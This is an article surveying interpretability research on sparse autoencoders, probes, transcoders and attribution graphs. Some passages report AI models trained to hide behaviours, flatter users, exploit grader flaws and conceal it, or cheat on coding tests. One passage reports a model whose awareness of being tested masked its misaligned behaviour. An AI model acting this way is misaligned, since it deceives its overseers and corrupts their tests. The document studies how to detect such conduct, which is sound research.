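The probes had to detect whether a user was asking Gemma 2 9B for something harmful, whether or not the model complied. The training data combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. The researchers disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, such as an instruction to play a character. They also turned some harmful-looking requests into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.

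For the unfamiliar data, they used other collections, two jailbreaks absent from the probes' training data, and new harmless instructions wrapped around the text, such as a request to repeat it in capitals. They used 4,046 training examples and 3,850 unfamiliar ones. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

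The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. The best single SAE feature couldn't separate the training examples properly. With about 20 features, the SAE probes were nearly perfect on familiar data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

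Part of the trouble was information that the SAE had lost. An activation is the sum of the reconstruction x̂ and the error e, so

w·x = w·x̂ + w·e

and a probe trained on x̂ can't use anything in e. Smith and colleagues trained dense probes on the reconstructions and found that this cost about 0.002 on familiar test data, but 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar data. Some of what helped the probe to generalise was evidently in the part that the SAE had failed to rebuild.

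The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. The dense probe scored 0.999, which left almost no room for improvement. SAE features had also helped to clean the training data. One of the best features for separating the two original collections responded to question marks, and the team then saw that only the harmless collection contained questions. They evened out such formatting differences before the main experiment, which presumably helped the dense probe too.

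Smith and colleagues gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. They wrote that their probing results alone wouldn't have justified this. They also cited other groups' poor results on probing, steering (in AxBench) and making a model forget dangerous knowledge, along with known defects such as absorption. They kept SAEs as a tool and expected them to remain useful for investigating puzzling behaviour, but guessed that the field had put somewhat too much effort into them.

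### 113 datasets

A result from a single task may depend on which task was chosen. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on 113 datasets, with questions such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and whether one sentence follows from another. The paper isn't fully independent of the DeepMind study, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

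With so many SAEs and settings to choose from, some SAE probe will beat the alternatives on a given dataset by luck. To avoid rewarding luck, the researchers chose a method before seeing the test results. They trained five kinds of ordinary classifier, picked the one that did best on validation data, and recorded its score on separate test data. Then they repeated the process with SAE probes added to the candidates. If SAE probes are worth having, the second score should be higher.

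With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe won the selection on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little there, so they made the task harder in four ways:

- They cut the training data, to as few as two examples.
- They made one answer much rarer than the other, down to 5% of the examples.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
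- They changed the test data, for example by translating it, in eight of the tasks.

On average, SAE probes did not improve results in the first three conditions, and in the fourth they often did worse than logistic regression, a standard dense probe.

One of the translated tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The best feature had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Its English results gave no sign that this would happen. Not every feature has this problem, since the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet did respond across languages. Accidental cues were a smaller part of the problem. When a language model ranked eight features by relevance and the researchers dropped the least relevant, the AUC on this task rose by only 0.024, far less than it had fallen after translation.

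Some early results favored SAE probes at least partly because they were compared with weak ordinary probes. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest value anywhere in a text, instead of its value on the last token. Their ordinary probe used the highest value of each coordinate in the activation, which works poorly, probably because single coordinates needn't mean anything. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same kind of SAE probe on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still read only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could learn which tokens to attend to.

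The same thing happened with mislabeled data. One feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, including some that a well-known dataset had marked as grammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the dataset's labels. But logistic regression trained on the faulty labels could also identify this kind of mistake.

The grammar feature had one advantage over logistic regression, which was that it agreed with the corrected labels considerably more often on the mislabelled sentences. The original argument predicted this kind of benefit, because a single feature has very little freedom to learn wrong labels. But the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

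In a post about their paper, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels say they "really wanted SAEs to win" and were repeatedly misled by promising results until they found a stronger baseline. They think the best remaining case for SAEs is interpretive work, such as finding accidental cues in a dataset. Labelled features on Neuronpedia made this much quicker. Their alternative to SAEs, looking at the texts that a dense probe scores highest, might miss a cue that was only the second or third most important.

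### What a failed probe shows

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected to treating sparse probing as a test of SAEs. Even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into understandable features, Marks would not expect sparse probes to generalise much better than dense ones. On this view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is.

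Even if an SAE recovers the model's features perfectly, a sparse probe on those features could do worse than a dense probe. Suppose the model has a separate feature for each of 50 kinds of harmful request and no feature for harm in general. A sparse probe limited to 20 features would miss 30 kinds, while a dense probe could combine all 50 directions in its single list of weights and catch every kind.

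Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that results slightly worse than the dense probe's would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggested that the SAE hadn't found the right concepts. Either harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts, or the SAE was bad at finding it. People need to detect harmful intent in either case, so a method that can't do it has a problem. Nanda added that the team had changed its priorities because of several failed applications, the known defects of SAEs, and how niche or contrived most of the successes had been.

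The evidence on this task seems to favour Nanda, though Marks is right about the general point. In the invented case, a dense probe trained on 20 kinds of request would learn only those 20 directions and fail on the rest, as the sparse probe does. The real dense probe hardly failed on unfamiliar data, so familiar and unfamiliar requests must have had something in common that a single direction could pick up, and no single SAE feature captured it well. Absorption could produce this result by merging the common part into many specific features, as "starts with s" was absorbed into "snake". This is only an inference, though, and a probe shows that information is readable, not that the model uses it. Smith and colleagues listed several explanations, including missing features and a fuzzy definition of harm, and guessed that the cause was a mixture of them.

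Marks also thought that interpretability as a whole was partly to blame. Someone who uses a dense probe only as a classifier learns nothing about how the model works, so when the probe does better, that shows the task didn't need interpretability. A fairer test would let a person read the features' labels and decide which ones a classifier may use. Marks and others had done this in 2024 with a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the features related to gender without using any examples labelled with gender.

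Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that this makes the demonstration less impressive, but still thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases like this one, where people know what they want to remove but have no data that isolates it. Another commenter doubted that such cases would come up often if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

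By the end of the discussion, the two sides were closer than they had first seemed. One member of the DeepMind team described SAEs as a neat technique in the same category as clustering algorithms, not a way to discover the directions a model truly uses. Marks agreed and had never expected more of them. But Marks wrote that researchers who had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts did need to change their minds substantially.

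### Suggesting what to look for

Nanda thought that most of the attractive applications of SAEs were in discovery, where a researcher doesn't yet know which concept matters. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend SAEs on this basis in *Position*. They point out that probing and steering require somebody to name the concept in advance, and that good methods already exist for working with named concepts. Those methods can't produce a list of candidate concepts that nobody has thought of.

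Their main example is a study, led by Movva, of what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protest get more clicks. The researchers compared this method with selecting features directly from the embeddings, asking a language model for hypotheses, and using older techniques based on topics or short phrases. The SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses, and people rated them as more helpful.

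A flawed feature can be much more useful for discovery than for detection. The invented coffee feature described earlier fired on only 24% of the passages that mention coffee, so it would be a poor detector, but it could still lead a researcher to hypothesize that coffee matters. The researcher would then have a language model mark every passage that mentions coffee, and use those marks instead of the feature to test the hypothesis. If the feature's label was wrong, this test would probably show it.

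For the same reason, success at discovery is little evidence that the features describe the model. The headline study used a model's embeddings to learn about headlines, and its hypotheses would be just as good even if the model didn't use those features. Peng and colleagues also mention studies that are closer to auditing. One compared the outputs of two versions of an open model and found that the larger was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts. Another looked for what predicts which of a model's answers people choose, and found that people often preferred toxic ones. Both findings describe behaviour, and *Position* doesn't compare either study with another method of finding the same thing.

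The DeepMind researcher who compared SAEs to clustering algorithms still wasn't sure that SAEs are the best source of hypotheses. They are expensive to train, and methods that use only a model's outputs can also suggest what to investigate.

### Looking for hidden behaviour

If SAEs are good at discovery, they should be useful in audits for unknown bad behaviour. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who didn't know this then looked for what was wrong with the model. Three found out, and SAEs were among the methods they used. But semantic search also worked well, and it needs no access to activations because it looks through the training data for texts with a given meaning. Marks took this mainly as a sign that training data are easier to understand without interpretability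 than he had realised.

Testing tools on a single model can't show which ones help most. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They instilled each behaviour with example conversations in some models and with documents describing it in others, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The co-authors include Marks as well as Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the DeepMind study.

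The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and had one extra tool. In the SAE version, the tool ran 50 general questions through the model and listed the 50 strongest features at each token, leaving out tokens where the features had no common theme. The agent then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

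With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its runs. SAEs helped little with any of the four kinds of training. The best tools used only the target's inputs and outputs. One raised the success rate to 58.0% by having a second language model write many text openings, without the usual chat format, for the target to continue. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

SAEs did help in one case, where a model had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent found this behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model. With the SAE, it saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and found the behaviour in 8 runs. Other tools still did better. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, and in 15 runs with each of two of the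 outside tools.

In another case, the agent failed to use relevant features. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE showed features for the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues found similar failures with other tools, so a better auditor might learn more from the same features. They also warn that behaviours instilled by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop on their own.

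These results fit poorly with the distinction between known and unknown concepts, because the agent didn't know what it was looking for and SAEs still helped it very little. One difference is that the researchers in the headline study had a number to predict, each headline's engagement, and could use it to pick out a handful of features. An auditor usually has no such number and has to decide which of thousands of active features matter.

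### Use in model assessments

Anthropic has continued to use SAEs on its own models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), which reports the company's pre-release tests, was its first to draw on mechanistic interpretability. Hua recounts in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that the model became more aware during training of when it was being tested, and that SAE features related to evaluations became active more often. Anthropic's researchers then steered the model with those features. Anthropic again experimented with SAE features as a practical tool in its February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, alongside activation oracles and attribution graphs.

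*White-Box Interpretability* summarizes the part of the system card that covers the April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. It reports that features for "rootkit/backdoor" and for malware became active while an early version of the model was exploiting a weakness it had found. The model's own description of the trick was "sneaky", so the features weren't the only warning sign.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers start with a transcript in which a model did something worrying and look for important features that were active in it. They can then use those features as probes to search other transcripts. Here the features help to explain bad behaviour, or to find more of it, after somebody has already noticed it.

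The procedure is unwieldy because even a short transcript can involve thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them for syntax or particular words. So Anthropic tried averaging the model's activations over a whole turn and training an SAE on the averages. In one test, a small open model was asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and it answered 95. An ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

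A language model judge preferred the turn-averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time, but they were worse for telling turns apart. The judge could pick the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with them, compared with 95% with ordinary features, which often contain specific words from the text. Both scores compare one SAE with another, so they don't show whether an auditor would learn more from either than from reading the transcript.

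## How much of the model's computation do the features leave out?

A list of features describes what a model represents, but not how the model uses it to produce an output. Suppose an SAE has found a real, correctly labelled feature for each day of the week and each number from one to seven. On the prompt "Three days after Friday is", the features for "Friday" and "three" are active in an early layer, and the feature for "Monday" is active in a later one. The model could have memorized the answers to all 49 combinations, counted forward one day at a time, or done a kind of arithmetic. Even a perfect list of features wouldn't show which method the model used, and you would need to know that to predict its answer to "ten days after Friday".

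Actual dictionaries also miss part of what the model represents, and this gap is easier to measure.

### What the reconstruction loses

The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders on two other Anthropic models. The transcoders' reconstruction error was about 11.5% for a small 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, even with 30 million features.

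The error varies by layer. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues reported transcoders for the open model Qwen3-8B with about 1.2 million features, which left 27% of the variance unexplained on average. When every layer had the same number of active features, the unexplained share was about 5–12% in the first few layers and more than 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting the transcoder choose how many features to use in each layer lowered the unexplained share in those middle layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Abstract features are common in middle layers, so the reconstruction may be worst in the layers researchers most want to study.

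Explained variance doesn't measure whether the missing part matters. Suppose an activation has 100 numbers that vary equally, and one of them determines whether the model answers "yes" or "no". A reconstruction that reproduces the other 99 exactly and replaces this one with its average has an explained variance of 0.99, but the model can no longer answer the question. The missing part could just as well be something that later layers don't use.

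Leaving out a rare feature also barely changes an average. Suppose 100 features of equal strength are active on each token, and the dictionary lacks one that occurs once in 100 million tokens. Its absence raises the unexplained share by one ten-billionth. The feature would appear only about 80 times in the training data of an SAE trained on 8 billion tokens, so giving it a unit would barely reduce the training loss.

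A more direct test is to run the model on the reconstruction, as Bricken and colleagues did with their one-layer model. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, did this for one layer at a time. They measured the loss in bits per token, where each extra bit means roughly that the model gives the correct token half the probability. The loss rose from 7.19 to 7.39 bits for GPT-2 Small and from 5.94 to 6.41 for Gemma 2B. For Llama 3 8B, whose normal loss was 5.29 bits, the result depended heavily on the layer:

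| Layer of Llama 3 8B | Loss with the reconstruction | Same top prediction as the model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 1% |
| 16 | 10.7 | 18% |
| 20 | 8.7 | 36% |
| 30 | 6.2 | 67% |

Giving every token the same probability would produce a loss of 17.0 bits, so the reconstruction at layer 4 ruined the model's predictions. Later layers contributed by amplifying the early errors. But these figures overstate the damage the SAEs would do as trained, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only 64 active features per token to make the models comparable, while the Llama SAEs normally use 192. The choice of layer also mattered much less for GPT-2.

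### A certificate for SAEs

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal used these measurements to build a *certificate*, an upper limit on the original model's average loss that they calculate by way of the SAE:

model's loss ≤ loss with the SAE + average change in loss + Δη

Here η is the share of new cases that need a feature the SAE never used on an earlier sample of text, and Δ is the largest possible difference between two losses, about 17 bits for Llama. For layer 30, the limit is 6.206 + 0.915 + 17 × 0.0029, or about 7.17 bits. Allowing for sampling error in 10,000 texts raises it to 7.92 bits, which holds with 95% confidence.

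Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal calculate the limit on Llama's loss through the SAE so that the limit becomes looser as the SAE does more damage. The damage counts twice, once in the loss with the SAE and again in the change in loss. If the limit is still below 17.0 bits, the loss from uniform guessing, they conclude that the SAE preserves enough information to reveal something about the model. Testing Llama directly could give a tighter limit, but that limit wouldn't depend on the SAE.

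This standard is easy to meet. They also calculated a stricter version, with a penalty for the number of feature sets that the earlier sample could have produced. Layer 20 passed this version with 450,000 test texts, although its reconstruction changed the model's top prediction 64% of the time. Layer 16 and the earlier layers they tested would have failed it with any amount of test data.

The guarantee covers the average loss on texts drawn independently from the same source as the test texts, and it requires the model and SAE to be fixed beforehand. In the experiments, it remained informative when the researchers replaced 15% of the tokens at random, but not when the text was entirely random. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal make clear that it doesn't cover what individual features mean or whether the model uses them. Because the guarantee limits only an average, it could also hold for an SAE that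 loses everything the model does on one prompt in a million.

### Features that are not single directions

SAEs are designed to find directions, but some of what a model represents has a different shape, such as the circle of the days of the week. If Monday is at 0° and each later day is 360/7, or about 51.4°, further round, Friday is four steps from Monday. Three more steps complete the circle, so three days after Friday is Monday. The rule "rotate by 51.4° for each day" covers all 49 combinations of seven starting days and seven offsets, as well as longer offsets such as "ten days after Friday".

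An SAE can reconstruct this circle perfectly with seven features, one pointing at each day, with only one active at a time. The feature directions still reflect the order of the days, since neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62 and days three steps apart have one of −0.90. But someone who reads the seven labels one by one could easily miss the rule that connects them.

The problem is worse for a quantity that varies continuously, such as position on a circle. Thirty evenly spaced directions can approximate any point on the circle with one active feature and a squared error of at most 1.1% of the point's squared length. Explained variance would be excellent, but the dictionary would contain thirty features for a single variable.

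Researchers have recently looked for such shapes, called *manifolds*, in the model's own computation. Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (October 2025) found geometric structure behind how a language model performs a counting task. Ameisen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a model adds two numbers. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used some features for the approximate size of the sum and others for its last digit, including one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how models represent numbers, and instead found parts of the activation that track a number's size and its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 or 100. Remainders repeat in a cycle, so a model can represent them as points on a circle and add them by rotation.

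Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as high- and low-precision versions of the same method, and admit that features may not be the most economical way to divide up the computation. Some important features, such as one for answers that begin with 95, don't fit the circular description either.

### How attribution graphs work

Anthropic's main attempt to find the connections between features is the *attribution graph*, which it introduced in March 2025. Ameisen and colleagues describe the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of the paper's prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The researchers wanted to know whether the model represents Texas as an intermediate step.

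1. *Replace the MLPs.* The researchers train a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Putting these features in place of the MLPs gives a *replacement model*.
2. *Hold attention fixed.* They run the original model on the prompt, record how much each attention head draws on each earlier token, and treat these amounts as constants. They do the same with the factors the model uses to rescale its activations. The direct effect of one feature on another is then a simple multiplication.
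3. *Add error nodes.* Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, they add the difference back as an error node, which has no interpretation. On this prompt, the corrected replacement model now gives exactly the original output.
4. *Compute influences.* The influence of one feature on another is its activation times the weight between them. If "Texas" has an activation of 2 and its weight to "say Austin" is 1.5, it contributes 3. All such contributions to a feature add up to its input.
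5. *Prune.* To measure indirect influence, they multiply the shares along each path. If "Texas" provides 60% of the input to "say Austin", and "Dallas" provides half of the input to "Texas", the path from "Dallas" has a strength of 0.3. They add up all the paths to the output and remove whatever matters least. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20%.
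6. *Test by intervention.* They group similar features by hand, suppress a group in the original model, and check whether the other groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

The Dallas graph contained a path through Texas, alongside a more direct one from Dallas to Austin. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than successful steering towards a topic, because the graph predicted a specific answer that was neither in the prompt nor what the new features represent.

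### How well the graphs match the model

Even a transcoder with no features would produce the exact match in step 3, because the error nodes would provide the whole output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match also holds only for the prompt in question, since every input has its own errors.

Using the features alone, without the error nodes, the best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Replacing every MLP at once is also a hard test, because each layer's errors affect the next.

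In one example graph with error nodes, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt, while the rest started at error nodes. A more lenient score, which also counts partial explanations, was 80%.

Ameisen and colleagues also found that the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When they disturbed the original and replacement models in the same way, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the two models diverged much more over later layers. The graphs are therefore more trustworthy for short steps than for long chains of influence.

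Some published interventions are weaker tests than they appear. Researchers usually suppressed whole groups of features and reported the layer where this had the largest effect. Their technique also guarantees some of the predicted effects on features in earlier layers, so the change in the model's output is better evidence. Even the output can be hard to interpret. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. If suppressing the features for the 9 had worked the same way, the model would have answered 92, but it answered 91.

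Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and the researchers say that even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. For instance, in about half of the rhyming couplets they examined, they found features for a line's final word, such as "rabbit", active before the model started writing the line. In the other half, either the model hadn't planned ahead or the transcoder had missed the plan.

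### What a graph of one prompt omits

The most serious omission in the original method was attention. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph showed that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. The graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War showed only that the model answered "B" because it had attended to option B.

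Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, largely filled this gap four months later. An attention head gives each earlier token a score that depends on two activations, one at the current token and one at the earlier token. If both activations are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = sum of (activation of i × activation of j × weight between i and j)

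where i is a feature at the current token and j is one at the earlier token. In a version of the prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", a feature for "Mary" at the current token interacted with one for "token after Mary" at the word "Sue". In the multiple-choice question, the heads looked for features that mark a correct answer. When the researchers suppressed these on option B and added them to another option, the model's choice changed accordingly.

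The new method's explanations may apply only to inputs very close to the prompt. Kamath and colleagues used SAEs on the residual stream instead of transcoders, because the alternatives produced larger errors, and as a result the steps through the MLPs are no longer linear. The method also doesn't automatically show why a head ignored the other tokens, although tokens compete for its attention.

Graphs also normally leave out inactive features, but sometimes a feature matters because something has switched it off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" features are on by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model makes up an answer, a researcher has to ask why these features were inactive, when millions of others were inactive too. Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

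Error nodes can also dominate a graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request, written in scrambled text, for password-stealing software. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. People who try to get around a model's safeguards often write strange prompts like this one, and a dictionary trained on ordinary text is likely to do worst on them.

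A single graph also doesn't show how general its mechanism is. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found that each "say *during*" feature was active on only some of them. Features became less general as the transcoder grew.

Many more people can now make these graphs. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia. In 2026, Neuronpedia added a tool from the group OpenMOSS that includes attention. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* tested the method on GPT-2's mechanism for deciding which of two numbers is greater, which other researchers had already worked out. Goodfire considered the replication a success, but saw hints that transcoders may divide up a computation differently from the model.

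### The right output by the wrong route

A transcoder learns to match the MLPs' outputs, but it may do so by a different method. The Dallas example shows how the sparsity penalty can encourage this. Suppose a model's first layer turns "Dallas" into "Texas", and its second layer turns "Texas" plus "capital" into "Austin". To represent this accurately, a transcoder needs two active features, one for each step.

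A cross-layer transcoder can represent both steps with one active feature. A feature in the first layer that fires on both "Dallas" and "capital" can add "Texas" to the first layer's output and "Austin" to the second's. Another feature, which fires on "Dallas" without "capital", adds only "Texas". The sparsity penalty favours this pair because it reproduces both layers perfectly in every case with no more than one feature active. The resulting graph would go straight from the prompt to "Austin" and leave out the step through Texas.

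*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this failure in a small logical model whose true steps are known. The transcoder represented multi-step computations as sums of one-step computations. The project lasted only a week, and its evidence from real language models is preliminary. In those models, single-layer transcoders sometimes produced a very different account of the same behaviour. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph did include Texas. That may be because a large model knows thousands of cities, and a shortcut for every combination of city and question would use up too much of the dictionary. Shortcuts are more likely for combinations that occur often.

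Transcoders that cover a single layer can have the same problem. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread uses a model that calculates absolute values with two neurons for each number. If the data often repeat one input, such as (1, −2, 3), a transcoder can use fewer active features by detecting the whole input and outputting (1, 2, 3) without calculating the absolute values.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a cross-layer transcoder may not compute things the way the model does. Cross-layer transcoders simplify graphs partly by removing repeated steps. On a prompt about capitals, single-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. If "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce each other from layer to layer in the real model, the simpler graph omits that interaction. Even a transcoder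 with no reconstruction error on its training data could have learned a different function from the model's, one that gives different results on unusual inputs.

### Is a complete account worth pursuing?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped aiming for a complete account of a model's computation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains the team's move from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving particular safety problems, starting with the simplest method that might work. The team had already lowered the priority of SAEs after they performed poorly as probes, and it wrote that the approximation error of SAEs "shows no signs of going away". It added that interventions are hard to interpret because models can compensate when a researcher disables one part, and that the behaviour people now worry about involves long chains of reasoning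 and tool use. An agent may produce many thousands of tokens, and each attribution graph covers the choice of only one.

The team called the ambitious project one bet among several, without claiming it was impossible, and wanted to judge it by its results on practical tasks instead of by reconstruction error. This was partly because the team had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between error and sparsity, and afterwards couldn't say what a lower but still substantial error meant for what SAEs can do.

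In its defense, the ambitious project had not had long to prove itself. Anthropic published its mathematical framework for transformers in December 2021, only four years before the DeepMind team announced its change of direction, and attribution graphs were less than nine months old at the time of that announcement. The work on attention is good evidence that more time could help, since it dealt with a major limitation within months. Progress on reconstruction is less encouraging. Ameisen and colleagues and Zhuo and colleagues both found that larger dictionaries reduce the error, but in late 2026 Zhuo and colleagues still left more than a quarter of the variance unexplained in a fairly small model. More time also helps only if the results arrive before people need them, and the DeepMind team wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, preferably sooner.

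The pragmatic case is strongest where a partial explanation has already been enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5's growing awareness of being tested had brought its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests down to 0%. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They computed the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better. The researchers could discover that the 0% was misleading without a full account of the model, but someone had to rule out that subtracting the direction had caused the misaligned behaviour in some other way. The DeepMind team describes this kind of check as a core difficulty. A better understanding of the mechanism would make it easier.

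Partial explanations are much less useful for showing that a model has no dangerous mechanism than for showing that it has one. Researchers need to find a mechanism only once to show that it exists, but finding nothing is strong evidence only if their method would probably have found a mechanism that was there. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden dangerous goal, and a method detects such goals 25% of the time, with no false alarms. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls only to 7.7%. If the method detected 95% of such goals, the chance would fall to about 0.6%.

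Lindsey and colleagues similarly think there is a very significant chance that attribution graphs would miss an important mechanism. They call the gaps in understanding "unacceptably large" for guaranteeing that powerful AI systems are aligned and controllable. Unlike the DeepMind team, they take this as a reason to keep closing the gaps.

Combining several partial methods can cover more than any one of them, but it can still leave gaps. For example, if five methods each detected a quarter of a model's hidden goals and their failures were unrelated, together they would still miss about 24%. Methods that depend on the same dictionary of features would probably do worse, because none of them could detect what it leaves out.

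## Can neurons or weights be read directly instead?

A model's neurons and weights are the model itself, so unlike a dictionary of features, they leave nothing out. Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed impossible to read. In the autumn of 2026, several of them argued that this belief had been mistaken, or at least that it no longer holds for current models.

Individual neurons are also more likely to be meaningful than individual coordinates of the residual stream. You can rotate the residual stream without changing what the model computes, but you can't do the same to the neurons, because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each one separately.

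In many current models, each neuron takes two weighted sums of the residual stream, a gate g and a second value u, and combines them:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into almost zero. If g is 3, a u of 2 gives an activation of about 5.7, and a u of −2 gives about −5.7. If g is −3, the gate is nearly closed, and a u of 2 gives only about −0.28. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, w, and adds the result to the residual stream. This adds a multiple of w when the activation is positive and subtracts one when it is negative, so one neuron can do two different jobs. Researchers assess the two signs separately and call each one a *pole*.

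### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish the view that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata worked on early studies of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata later started a project at OpenAI in which GPT-4 described GPT-2's neurons. Only about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable, even by the project's most generous measure.

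Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, retracts most of this. It argues against the superposition hypothesis as an explanation of polysemanticity. If a network grouped unrelated things in one neuron only because it had too few neurons, many groupings would work about equally well, and knowing one thing a neuron responds to would give you almost no information about the others.

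Cammarata thinks most neurons that look like this are the result of *recursive generalization*. A neuron first responds to one thing, then during training comes to respond to related things, and then to things related to those. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy". Later in training it also responded to "diy", and later still to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those two letters side by side. Without knowing this history, someone examining the finished neuron would see no apparent connection between "iy" and "do it yourself".

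Much of the evidence comes from InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable, and superposition seemed to be the reason. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that researchers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had coarser neurons, such as a single one for cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. They should have had the most superposition if a shortage of neurons were the cause.

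According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now says that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both. Cammarata also withdraws the example that introduced superposition to the field, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. No later neuron reads that combination, and Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

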